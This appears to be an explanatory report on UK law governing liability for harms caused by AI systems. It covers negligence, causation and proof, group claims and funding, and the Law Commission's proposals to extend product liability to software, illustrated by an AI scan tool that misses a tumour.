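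The High Court thought the claim had no realistic prospect of success, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Harbottle & Lewis' *High Court claim involving claimed Bitcoin creator* explains the Court of Appeal's reasoning that the developers had arguably taken on a role in which they made decisions about other people's property on their behalf. The developers decided which bugs to fix, and choosing to leave a bug alone could matter as much as choosing to fix it.

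*Tulip Trading* is a fairly weak authority for the taskforce's suggestion. The court found only that there was a serious issue to be tried, as DLA Piper's *Take Tulip developers of bitcoin may owe fiduciary duties after all* (2023) points out. The main claim also concerned a fiduciary duty, which requires loyalty to someone else's interests, rather than an ordinary duty to take reasonable care. But the reasoning about control applies quite naturally to a company that regularly updates a hospital's scan tool and is the only one that can.

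One worry is that developers will stop sending out updates. A&O Shearman replies that a developer which fails to fix a known problem may breach a duty it already owes, and that more people will suffer losses and bring claims. This answer is convincing for the scan tool, since its developer probably owes patients a duty with or without updates. It is less convincing for a company whose duty is doubtful. If such a company would owe no duty to the people its system injures without an update, more injuries would not necessarily mean more compensation, and sending an update might give those people a claim. The company would still have other reasons to fix the problem, including its contracts and the risk of losing customers.

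### What reasonable care requires

A developer that owes a duty of care must take the care that a reasonable company in its position would take, but it does not have to guarantee that its system will always work. Mandagere reports that the taskforce regards expert evidence and industry guidance as a "useful yardstick". This includes guidance from the AI Standards Hub, a British source of information on AI standards. A court might also examine how the developer chose and tested its model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI for the task.

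Because the scan tool's reasoning is opaque, the taskforce expects courts to focus on the developer's training data and tests. If the tool had been trained almost entirely on scans of older patients, the patient's expert could argue that a competent developer would have tested it separately on younger people, or at least warned hospitals that it hadn't done so. But if a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict the error, the claim might fail even though the tool was plainly wrong.

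The standard is different for professionals such as radiologists. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), doctors are not normally negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that the *Bolam* test will remain central when clinicians use AI.

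A radiologist could fail that test by approving the tool's results without checking them, or by using it without understanding its limits. The taskforce applies similar reasoning to other professions. A solicitor may be negligent for using an untested system, putting a client's confidential documents into an insecure one, or failing to tell the client that AI was used. A solicitor who does tell the client can still be negligent if the work is careless.

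Professionals may also be negligent for *not* using AI. If a tool is good at finding cancerous tumours, a radiologist who does not use it may have to justify that choice. The taskforce also gives the example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider using AI to review a very large number of documents. A&O Shearman asks why the choice of tool should not be left to the professional when several would do the job. Leaving it to the professional seems right when the results are similar, but a radiologist would find it hard to defend a choice that left many more tumours undetected.

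Radiologists must therefore use a tool that may be better than they are at finding tumours, but be ready to overrule it. *Bolam* gives them some protection, since a reasonable decision to trust or reject the tool is not negligent just because it turns out to be wrong. Clyde & Co advises clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used one, what they asked and why they agreed with the answer. If the radiologist acted reasonably and the tool was wrong, a claim based on the radiologist's negligence would fail, and the patient would have to rely on the trust's non-delegable duty or sue the companies that supplied the tool.

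### When the victim is partly at fault

A liable defendant may pay less if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the harm. Under this partial defence, called contributory negligence, the court can reduce the damages by a share it considers fair, based on how much each side was at fault and how far the claimant's fault contributed to the harm. If full compensation were £100,000 and the court put the claimant's share at 20%, the claimant would receive £80,000.

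Mishcon de Reya gives the taskforce's example of a person who follows a driving route planned by an AI system, knowing that it is hazardous, when a safer one is available. Other examples include ignoring a system's instructions or failing to step in when errors first appear. Morgan (2026), in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?*, adds that courts may be less ready to blame private individuals than businesses, depending on the facts.

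The defence would rarely affect patients like the one in the scan example, who did not operate the tool and probably did not know the hospital was using it. A court might reduce the damages if the patient had ignored repeated requests to come back for another scan. The radiologist's mistakes would not reduce the damages, because they were not the patient's fault, though a developer that paid in full could claim contribution from the trust.

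## How could a claimant prove the case, and afford to bring it?

A patient who shows that a developer owed a duty of care and tested its scan tool badly must still prove that the bad testing caused the harm. This often requires evidence that the developer holds and experts the patient cannot easily afford.

### More likely than not

The standard of proof in civil cases is the balance of probabilities. A judge treats an alleged fact as true if they think it more than 50% likely, and as false otherwise.

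To prove causation, a claimant must usually show that they would not have suffered the harm but for the defendant's breach. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a casualty doctor wrongly sent home a night watchman who was vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic, and the man died. His widow lost because an antidote could not have reached him in time even if the doctor had treated him properly.

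The patient with the missed tumour has to show that a properly tested tool would probably have marked it, and that earlier treatment would probably have made a difference. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two, because his chance of a cure was below 50% even before the delay.

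### Why AI makes proof harder

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the taskforce thinks that in many cases an AI system's autonomy is irrelevant to causation. If a hospital used the scan tool on children after the supplier had said it worked only on adults, the judge would ask whether the hospital would have found the tumour had it followed the instructions. Nobody would need to know how the tool produced its result.

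Proof is harder when the claim depends on what the system would have done if someone had trained, tested or set it up properly. Engineers often cannot trace an output to a particular gap in the training data. Many systems, especially chatbots, can respond differently to the same input, so a correct answer on the second attempt proves little. A cancer patient may not discover a mistake for years, and by then the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model. Any logs are probably with the developer, the cloud company or the hospital.

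The taskforce's draft distinguished evidential uncertainty, where someone has destroyed the relevant material or never collected it, from scientific uncertainty, where the system is too opaque to explain. Judges deal with the two differently.

### What error rates can prove

Suppose the scan tool misses 6 tumours in every 100, and a properly tested tool would miss 4. The better tool would also have missed about 4 of those 6, so the fault accounts for the other 2. The chance that the fault caused any one miss is therefore one in three. A patient who has only these figures cannot show that the fault probably caused the miss, so the claim fails.

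| Tumours the faulty tool misses (per 100) | Tumours a properly tested tool would also miss | Misses due to the fault | Chance that the fault caused a particular miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 60% |

A patient could succeed in the last row but not in the middle one, where the probability that the fault caused the missed tumour is exactly 50% and the law requires more than 50%. The fault must therefore more than double the number of missed tumours.

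These percentages hold only if the better tool would catch every tumour that the faulty one catches, and real tools may miss different tumours. Suppose the faulty tool would catch 2 of the 4 tumours that the better tool misses. The better tool would then catch 4 of the 6 that the faulty tool misses, which raises the chance from one in three to two in three. The patient could then win even though neither tool's error rate has changed, so it would be worth paying an expert to find out which tumours each tool misses as well as how many.

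English judges have used this kind of arithmetic. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), women who had suffered blood clots sued the makers of newer contraceptive pills. They needed to show that these pills at least doubled the risk compared with older ones. The judge found that the risk was only about 1.7 times as high, so the claims failed.

But in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), several Supreme Court judges warned that figures about a group do not by themselves show what happened to one member of it. A 35-year-old patient may differ from the average patient in the test data. If the developer trained the tool mainly on older people's scans, the patient's expert would want the error rate for younger people, which might be far higher. The figures also need to be reliable, and a difference of 2 in a test on 100 tumours could easily arise by chance.

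The result is all or nothing. If every patient had only the statistics as evidence, a developer whose tool missed 6 tumours in 100 would pay none of those 6 patients, although its fault had harmed 2 of them. If the tool missed 10 in 100, the developer would pay all 10 patients in full, including the 4 whose tumours a good tool would have missed anyway.

### Running the system again

The patient's best evidence may come from testing the tool on their own scan. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes how experts could review the prompts given to a system and test different scenarios, and A&O Shearman mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. An expert could run the scan through the original tool and then through a version trained on a wider range of patients. If only the second version marked the tumour, the patient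 would have much better evidence than an average error rate.

Variable outputs are less of a problem if the expert can run the system many times. Suppose a chatbot gave a dangerous answer in 700 of 1,000 runs without a safeguard, and in only 50 with it. A judge could then conclude that the safeguard would probably have prevented the harm.

These experiments require access to the version of the system that made the mistake, and agreement or a ruling on what a careful developer would have done differently. An expert might be able to retrain a small scan tool, but few claimants could afford to retrain a foundation model.

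### When the defendant kept no records

If the logs are missing because of the defendant's breach, the judge can take that into account. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a shipping company had failed to measure the noise that a seaman worked in, which made it harder to prove that the noise had damaged his hearing. The Court of Appeal said that in such a case judges should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically.

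Mandagere reports that the taskforce would apply this approach to an application developer that should have recorded a system's inputs but did not, or to a professional who should have written down why they relied on an output. The patient would first have to show that the developer should have kept the record. A developer that deleted its logs on a reasonable schedule, before anyone complained, might not have breached any duty. The patient also needs some evidence for the court to view benevolently, because a missing log does not show that a better tool would have found the tumour.

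### Exceptions to the but-for test

Sometimes several parties' mistakes combine. Suppose a data firm mislabelled scans, the application developer set the tool's threshold too high and the hospital supplied blurred images. If any two of these mistakes were enough to make the tool miss the tumour, each party could say that the tool would have missed it anyway because of the other two mistakes.

Courts can avoid that result by asking whether each breach materially contributed to the damage. Mishcon de Reya explains that the final Legal Statement added this principle, which already applies in some industrial disease and clinical negligence cases and which the Supreme Court recently endorsed more generally. The taskforce saw no reason in principle not to apply it to AI. It would not help the patient with the one-in-three chance, though, because that patient cannot show that the fault contributed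 to the missed tumour.

That patient would need the more generous exception from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). The claimants had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working for several employers who had carelessly exposed them to it. They could not prove scientifically which employer's asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that they only had to prove that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. A fault that raises the number of missed tumours from 4 to 6 increases the risk by half, so the patient could win if the exception applied.

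According to A&O Shearman, courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, although some lawyers argue that they should. A business that lost money through an opaque trading system is therefore less likely than the patient to be able to rely on it. Even in injury cases, the exception is narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby's blindness could have resulted from excess oxygen or from any of several natural conditions. The House of Lords held that adding one more possible cause was not enough to prove causation, and it did not overrule that decision in *Fairchild*.

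An expert can often run a scan through the tool again, but nobody can repeat a worker's exposure to asbestos. This difference may count against the patient, because a judge might decide that causation was expensive to prove rather than impossible. Even if the judge made an exception based on risk, the patient might not receive full compensation. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made each employer pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that rule a few weeks later, but only for mesothelioma.

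### When someone else's act breaks the chain

A defendant whose breach was a but-for cause of the harm may still escape liability if a later event, such as a criminal's deliberate misuse of the AI system, breaks the chain of causation. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* presents this as a general rule that protects both the developer and the professional, but the taskforce makes an exception for rare "source of danger" cases.

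The chain of causation is also likely to hold if the defendant had a duty to prevent the crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and had to pay for what a thief stole while he was out. Similarly, a company that promised to keep intruders out of a hospital's AI system and then left it unprotected could hardly argue that an intruder broke the chain.

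Developers might also argue that the AI system itself broke the chain of causation by learning to behave in a way nobody chose. The taskforce accepted in its draft that this was possible but thought courts would be slow to agree. Mandagere reports that it compared the system to a child, whose deliberate act does not usually relieve a careless adult of liability. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned in its response to the draft, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), that treating learned behaviour as a break would leave injured people without redress. The objection is strong because the definition of AI in the Legal Statement covers only systems whose outputs nobody determined in advance, so if unpredictability alone broke the chain, developers would have a defence in almost every case.

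### Getting hold of the evidence

Some victims will not know that AI was involved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says people are often unaware that an AI system has affected them. The patient might learn about the scan tool only by asking the trust for their medical records.

Once a claim is under way in England and Wales, each side normally has to disclose relevant documents, including those that damage its own case. These could include logs, test results and internal emails about the tool's weaknesses. A court can order disclosure before the claim starts, but only from a likely defendant and where this would help to resolve the dispute fairly or save costs. The person asking usually pays for this early disclosure. A claimant also cannot obtain a log that the developer never made.

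The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which represents claimants' lawyers, considers the period before a claim the most difficult. It gives the example of a fridge that catches fire after a software update. The owner has the fridge but not the software, so cannot look for the fault. The manufacturer may blame the company that made the AI chip, which is probably abroad, and the owner may then have to argue about which country's courts can hear the claim. An NHS patient harmed by an AI tool can avoid part of this problem by suing the trust for breach of its non-delegable duty, but may still need evidence from the developer to prove that the tool was at fault.

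### Paying for the claim

A claim about the scan tool could need a radiologist, a cancer specialist and an expert in machine learning. Legal aid does not cover most injury claims, so claimants usually rely on no-win, no-fee agreements, under which the solicitor bears much of the risk of losing. The association says uncertainty about causation makes that risk very large and will leave some claimants unable to find a lawyer.

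The losing side in English litigation normally pays the winner's legal costs as well as its own. *Good debate, wrong conclusions*, by Hausfeld, a law firm that acts for claimants, points out that successful defendants in the United States do not get this protection. But since 2013, a claimant who loses a personal injury case in England and Wales does not usually have to pay the defendant's costs, unless they were dishonest or had no reasonable basis for suing. Scotland has a similar rule.

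A small company that has lost £60,000 because of a faulty AI accounting tool faces a greater risk, because it has no such exemption and the developer's legal costs could exceed the sum in dispute. For most claims of up to £10,000, the small claims procedure limits what the loser pays, but it also prevents the winner from recovering most of what it spent on lawyers.

### Suing as a group

An AI system can harm many people slightly. If an app wrongly charged 100,000 customers £50 each, the total would be £5 million, but hardly anyone would hire an expert to recover £50. Each customer would have to sign up to an opt-in claim, whereas an opt-out claim covers everyone in a defined group except those who ask to leave. Squire Patton Boggs' *Law Commission Considering a New Consumer Class Actions Regime* says opt-out claims are in practice available only for breaches of competition law, in a specialist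 tribunal.

Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, tried to get round this limit in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) by using an old rule that lets one person represent others with the same interest. He sued on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent, and his lawyers suggested damages of £750 each. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the data protection law at the time required proof that each person had suffered damage or distress.

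The court said a representative could still ask it to decide the issues that everyone shared, leaving individuals to claim damages later. For the scan tool, a judge could first decide whether the developer had tested it properly. Each patient would then have to prove that a better tool would have found their tumour and that earlier treatment would have helped. The first stage would produce no damages, so funding for it would be hard to find. In 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to revive a representative claim for about 1.6 million people whose hospital records an NHS trust had passed to DeepMind, Google's AI company.

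The government has asked the Law Commission to consider a class action for consumers. McGuireWoods' *Product Liability and Mass Tort Monitor* (2026) expects a report to take 18 months to three years, and any legislation to take several more years. The project concerns consumer law, so it may help the app's customers more than NHS patients. Scotland is reviewing opt-out claims separately, and Scottish courts have no experience of them, according to CMS.

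### Proposals to make claims easier

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank, wants to go further. Its *Empowering people to hold tech accountable* (Swee Leng Harris, November 2026) argues that court procedure protects technology companies from the people they harm. It calls for legislation to let campaign groups sue these companies in the public interest, and to create opt-out claims against them, including for workers. It also proposes limiting the costs a losing claimant must pay in public interest cases, as courts already can when someone challenges a government decision.

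The other two recommendations concern litigation funding, in which an investor pays for a claim in return for a share of the proceeds. IPPR wants funders to be regulated, but it also wants to reverse *PACCAR*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that made many of their agreements unenforceable. The government has set no date for reform. Rose (2026) reports in *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits* that the government was still looking for "a new legislative vehicle" in September.

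IPPR cites YouGov polling in which two-thirds of people thought it important to enforce the law against technology giants, but this support may not extend to opt-out claims, which can include people without their consent. The Law Gazette reports an Ipsos survey, for a report critical of class actions, in which 69% of adults did not know they could be included in a claim this way. A similar share thought consent should be necessary, and 79% worried about hidden costs.

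Lawyers and funders can also take much of what claimants win. IPPR cites the Post Office scandal, in which faulty software led to hundreds of wrongful accusations, as an example of harm from technology. When 555 sub-postmasters settled their case for £57.75 million in 2019, roughly £46 million went to lawyers and funders. This is a good argument for regulating funders, but the sub-postmasters might never have brought the case without funding. In *The damagingly slow development of collective redress procedures in the United Kingdom*, Higgins (2026) considers the risk of abuse outside the United States vastly overstated.

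### Does proof itself need to be easier?

None of IPPR's five recommendations would help the patient with a one-in-three chance, whose problem is causation. In March 2026, Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the Law Gazette that it needed to be "easier to legally prove what caused AI harm". He did not propose a particular rule. One possibility is to make the defendant disprove part of the claim. The Law Commission has since suggested doing this in product liability, through a presumption of defect.

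In July the Law Society welcomed the final Legal Statement. But Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports that the Society's vice president, Brett Dixon, still saw uncertainty about cases where there is harm but no evidence of negligence. Making causation easier to prove would not help in those cases, because the claimant would have no breach to connect to the harm.

Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Legal Statement, thinks the causation gap is more theoretical than real. He told the Law Gazette that there is nearly always a person who decided to use the AI, and that courts have managed to decide difficult cases such as those involving mesothelioma. The taskforce considers the problems of proof no worse than those in other fields. Existing rules also let judges fit the remedy to the evidence, whereas a general presumption could make a careful developer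 pay for a tumour that no tool would have found.

Lavy's argument is convincing where an expert can rerun the system or a careless user is plainly to blame, but weaker where the system is opaque and the developer has since withdrawn it. Judges can adapt the law only when someone brings them a case, and the mesothelioma victims in *Fairchild* lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal before they won in the House of Lords. The first person to ask for a similar exception for AI will need lawyers willing to risk the same defeats.

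## Is an AI system a product whose maker must pay without proof of fault?

Under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (the Act), the producer of a defective product must compensate the people it injures, however careful the producer was. A patient harmed by an AI scan tool might win under the Act without showing that the developer had tested it badly, because the patient would only have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

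Parliament passed the Act to implement a 1985 European directive. Thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that disabled thousands of babies, had shown how hard it was for families to prove a manufacturer negligent. The directive suited drugs, cars and kettles, but it does not suit software well.

The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, published provisional proposals for updating the Act on 8 October 2026. It will take comments until 14 January 2027 and expects to publish a final report in late 2027, according to its *Product liability*. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2024) accepts that changing the rules in Great Britain would also require a new Act of Parliament.

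### Software in a robot and software from the internet

The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components and raw materials. A robot or a car is clearly goods, and if its software makes it dangerous, the product itself is unsafe. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the Act will therefore apply to AI in a tangible product, but that the status of "pure software" is a matter for the Law Commission's review.

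Software that arrives over the internet probably falls outside the 1987 Act. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a judge in the Court of Appeal said that a disk containing a program was goods but the program itself was not. The same court held in *Computer Associates v Software Incubator* (2018) that downloaded software was not goods under the law on commercial agents, although the EU's Court of Justice later took the opposite view in that case. Neither case concerned the Act, so the point remains open. But the Act expressly mentions electricity, which suggests that Parliament would also have mentioned software if it had meant to include it.

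The patient can rely on the Act if the scan tool comes built into a scanner, but probably not if the hospital downloads the same code onto its own computers. This distinction is hard to defend, because the tool misses the same tumours in both cases.

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) included the question of whether product liability should cover software supplied in intangible form. The Commission now proposes a definition of "product" that covers software and AI systems however they reach the customer. It also proposes widening the meaning of "supply" to include downloads and other digital means. This matters when a tool runs on the developer's computers and the hospital using it never receives a copy.

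A developer might still argue that its tool only gave the radiologist wrong information. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who did so suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. UK judges may consider the decision but do not have to follow it. The case also seems easy to distinguish, because the newspaper merely carried a columnist's advice, whereas the scan tool generates the result and has no other purpose.

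The distinction will be harder to draw for the design features of social media and other online platforms, which the proposed definition also covers. The Commission would treat the feature that chooses a teenager's next video as a product, but the video itself might be mere information. American courts already disagree about digital products. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) mentions a gambling app that courts treated as a product in one state but not in another. An express definition would spare UK courts the argument over whether such an app is a product.

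### Which companies could be liable

The Act imposes liability on the manufacturer, a company that puts its own brand on someone else's product, and the business that imports the product into the UK. Other suppliers, such as shops, are liable only if the injured person asks them who made or imported the product and they fail to answer within a reasonable time. The Department of Health (Northern Ireland)'s *Consumer Protection (Northern Ireland) Order 1987* advises health bodies to keep accurate records because they too may be liable. But a hospital that uses a scan tool on its patients probably does not supply the tool to anyone, so the main target of a claim would be the application developer.

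The Commission would add online marketplaces, fulfilment service providers (companies that store and dispatch goods for other sellers) and the UK representatives of foreign manufacturers to the list of possible defendants. An injured person would then be more likely to find a defendant in the UK. But if a hospital buys a subscription to a scan tool directly from a company in California, no marketplace or fulfilment provider is involved. Unless the company had a UK representative, an injured patient might still have to sue it abroad or persuade an English court to hear the claim.

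The change could be greatest for foundation model developers. A component can itself be a product, so the maker of a faulty brake is liable alongside the maker of the car. But a model inside a robot is probably not a product if it is only software, so at present only the robot's maker would be strictly liable for the model's faults. Under the proposed definition, the model's developer could be strictly liable too, even though the taskforce thinks the developer would rarely be liable in negligence.

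The Act gives component makers a defence if the fault lies wholly in the design of the finished product or in instructions from its maker. If the application developer set the scan tool's threshold so high that it ignored small tumours, the foundation model developer could use this defence and blame the tool's design. That defence would be harder to use if the model misread a common type of image and the fault appeared in every product built on the model. The Commission wants to keep the existing defences but update them for digital products.

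Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. The Act protects people who supply a product outside any business and without seeking a profit, so a student who shares a model for free would have a defence. A company that gives its model away to attract customers to its paid services probably would not. The EU's new directive expressly excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. However, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for it.

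Users may also change a model after they get it. The Act has no special rule for this, and the Commission proposes to clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply. Under the EU directive, a person who does so outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts the product on the market or into service, counts as its manufacturer. If the UK adopted the same rule, a hospital that retrained the scan tool on its own patients' images might become strictly liable for it, which would give hospitals a good reason to leave retraining to the developer.

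### What people are entitled to expect

A product is defective under the Act if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The judge considers all the circumstances, including how the producer marketed the product, what warnings it gave, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when the producer supplied it. A product does not become defective merely because a safer one comes out later.

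The word "entitled" means that the test can require more or less safety than the public actually expects. Most people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll wanted AI products proved safe before release, but a judge would not have to find a scan tool defective just because it fell short of that standard. Likewise, if most patients assumed that AI tools were unreliable, developers would not gain the right to sell unreliable ones.

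Judges have disagreed about what the public is entitled to expect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), more than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no way to screen for it. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even though the authority could not have avoided the infections. He reasoned that considering what the producer could have done would bring negligence back into the Act.

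Later judges took a more flexible approach. *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) concerned an artificial hip whose steel stem broke about three years after the operation. Mr Justice Hickinbottom thought a judge could consider whether a safer design was practicable, what regulators had approved and what the manufacturer had told surgeons. He found the hip was not defective. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), more than 300 patients sued over hips in which metal rubbed against metal and shed debris into the body. Mrs Justice Andrews held that shedding debris was not a defect in itself, since all such hips did it. The patients also failed to show that their hips were significantly more likely to need replacing than hips of other designs.

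The Supreme Court compared products in a similar way in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), a Scottish case about another metal-on-metal hip. Mr Hastings cited surgeons' concerns and the manufacturer's withdrawal of the product. He lost because the statistics did not show that the hip was less safe than those surgeons would otherwise have used.

This comparison could decide the case about the scan tool. Suppose the tool misses 6 tumours in every 100, rival tools miss 4, and radiologists working alone miss 10. If the hospital would otherwise have bought a rival tool, *Hastings* supports a comparison with the rivals, and the patient has a good argument. If it would otherwise have relied on radiologists alone, the tool looks safe, and the patient may lose even though they don't have to prove carelessness.

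Legal Theory Blog summarises an argument by Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, that AI products show "behavior" rather than the static condition of a traditional product. This creates a difficulty because the law has standards for the behaviour of people and companies but not for that of products. A chatbot might answer a medical question safely 999 times and dangerously once. A judge who followed Burton's approach might compare the dangerous answer to an infected bag of blood, while one who followed Hickinbottom's would probably consider how often such answers occurred, how bad they were and whether the developer could practicably have prevented them.

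The Commission agrees that the present test leaves courts unsure what to consider, and proposes "a clearer and more structured framework". The framework's final wording could matter as much as the decision to include software. Requiring judges to weigh the cost of a safer design would favour developers, while barring them from considering whether developers could have avoided the danger would make liability much stricter. The EU directive adds several factors for digital products, including cybersecurity requirements and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Another factor is whether a product designed to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so, which might help a patient whose tumour an AI system missed.

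### Presuming a defect

The claimant must prove the defect, as Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* points out, but does not always have to explain its cause. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a mountain bike's handlebar snapped and the rider fell. The Court of Appeal held that he did not need to prove how the weakness had arisen, because handlebars should not snap in ordinary use.

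By the same reasoning, a family would not have to explain why a cleaning robot ran into an infant. The patient's position is weaker because even an excellent scan tool misses some tumours, so one mistake does not show that the tool is defective. The patient would need test results for the tool and its rivals, and the developers probably hold most of those results.

The Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The court would assume that the tool was defective unless the developer proved otherwise. A developer with good test results could do so quite easily, but one that had tested its tool badly or thrown the results away might not be able to.

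Even if a court presumes that a product is defective, the claimant must still prove that the defect caused the harm. Under the ordinary rules, a patient would lose if there were only a one-in-three chance that the defect caused the missed tumour. For exceptionally difficult cases, the Commission also proposes a "risk-sharing mechanism". It could, for example, pay claimants in proportion to the probability that the defect harmed them, an approach the House of Lords briefly adopted for asbestos victims in *Barker v Corus*.

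Suppose the defective tool misses 6 tumours where a sound one would have missed 4, and each of the 6 patients has lost £90,000.

| Rule | Each patient receives | Developer pays in total | Loss the defect caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule (more likely than not) | £0 | £0 | £180,000 |
| Payment in proportion to probability | £30,000 | £180,000 | £180,000 |

Proportional payment makes the developer pay the right total, but it gives the two patients harmed by the defect only a third of what they should receive and also pays four patients whom the defect did not harm. It could also be unfair to developers if it applied only when claimants would otherwise lose. A developer whose tool missed 10 tumours instead of 4 would then pay all 10 patients in full, because each could show a 60% probability that the defect caused their tumour to be missed. To be consistent, a court would have to give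 each of those patients 60% of full compensation, and claimants' lawyers would object.

### Which losses count

The Act covers death, personal injury and damage to private property worth more than £275, but not the cost of the defective product itself or damage to business property. Damage to a laptop used mainly for freelance work is therefore not covered, even if the laptop also holds family photographs. The Commission would allow compensation for property with both private and professional uses, and for the destruction or corruption of data. Under those changes, the owner could claim for the lost photographs if a faulty AI assistant wiped the laptop.

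The Act's definition of personal injury includes mental as well as physical impairment, but courts have not settled how far claims for psychiatric harm can go. In negligence, the Supreme Court held in *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024) that relatives cannot normally claim for the trauma of watching someone die from a disease that doctors failed to diagnose. It is unclear whether the same rule would prevent a claim under the Act by a daughter who developed a psychiatric illness after the patient with the missed tumour died. The Commission proposes a new framework for psychiatric harm, which could be especially important for social media because the alleged injuries are often psychiatric.

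The Commission's key proposals do not include liability for pure economic loss. The small company that lost £60,000 because of a faulty AI accounting tool would therefore still need a claim in contract or negligence. The same applies to most business losses from cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyberattack losses, building on the Commission's review.

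### Unknown dangers and systems that keep learning

A producer can escape strict liability under the Act through the development risks defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge, when it supplied the product, was not advanced enough for a producer of such products to be expected to discover the defect. Supporters of the defence say companies would be reluctant to develop new drugs and other useful products without it. Critics say it leaves victims without compensation in the kind of case that led to the directive, since the makers of thalidomide might have tried to use it.

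The European Commission argued that the UK's wording was too generous to producers. The Court of Justice rejected the complaint in 1997, but said that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible at the time, not what was usual in the industry. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), an elastic strap on a pushchair accessory sprang back and injured a boy's eye. The company said nobody had reported such an accident before, but the Court of Appeal rejected this defence because a simple test would have revealed the danger.

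AI developers may find the defence difficult to use for similar reasons. They can test a scan tool on thousands of images before they sell it, and a fault that shows up in such a test was discoverable. In the blood case, Burton also held that a producer cannot rely on the defence once the general danger is known, even if it cannot tell which items are affected. That could rule out the defence for missed tumours, because everyone in the industry knows that scan tools sometimes miss them.

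The exhaustively tested cleaning robot is a harder case. It is a tangible product, and a judge would probably find that people are entitled to expect a household robot not to injure a baby. The makers would then have to rely on the development risks defence. They would probably lose on Burton's approach, because it is well known that moving machines can hit people. They might win if the judge instead held that the defence fails only when someone could have discovered the particular fault in the software.

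CMS's *Product Liability reform* reports that the Law Commission's review was to consider whether this defence needed amending. The Commission has provisionally decided to keep it. The EU directive also keeps it, but allows member states to remove it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies this.

Another defence applies if the defect did not exist when the producer supplied the product. This suits a car that rusts, but it works badly for a system that continues to learn. Suppose the scan tool was accurate when the hospital bought it, but then learned from busy radiologists' corrections to ignore faint shadows. The developer would say that the defect came later, but the patient could reply that a tool able to learn this was defective from the start. The patient's reply seems good if the developer chose to let the tool learn without checking the results.

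The EU directive goes further and removes the defence where the defect comes from software updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. The Law Commission has promised to update the defences for digital products, which could include a similar rule. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers would have reason to support one, because it feared that courts would treat learned behaviour as a break in the chain of causation.

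### The ten-year limit

A claimant normally has three years to sue, counted from the date of the damage or, if later, the date they could reasonably have known about it. The Act extinguishes every claim ten years after the producer supplied the product, even if the victim does not know about the harm.

The ten years run from the date of supply rather than the date of the scan. If a developer supplied a scanner with a built-in tool in 2028, a patient whose tumour it missed in 2037 would have until 2038 to claim. A patient who discovered the mistake in 2039 would be too late, but could still sue in negligence, because English law has no equivalent limit for personal injury claims of that kind.

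The Commission would extend the limit to 25 years for latent harm, which takes a long time to appear. It would also restart the period whenever a producer substantially modified the product. Developers of AI tools may release several major updates a year, so what counts as substantial could determine whether the limit ever expires. If every update counted, a developer that kept updating its tool would remain open to claims for longer than one that stopped.

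### The missed tumour under the old and new rules

For a patient in Manchester whose hospital downloaded the scan tool, the proposals would have these effects.

| Issue | Present Act | Law Commission's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Is the downloaded tool a product? | Probably not | Yes |
| Is the foundation model a product? | Probably not | Probably |
| Who must prove or disprove a defect? | The patient, if the tool is a product at all | The patient, or the developer if the difficulties are exceptional |
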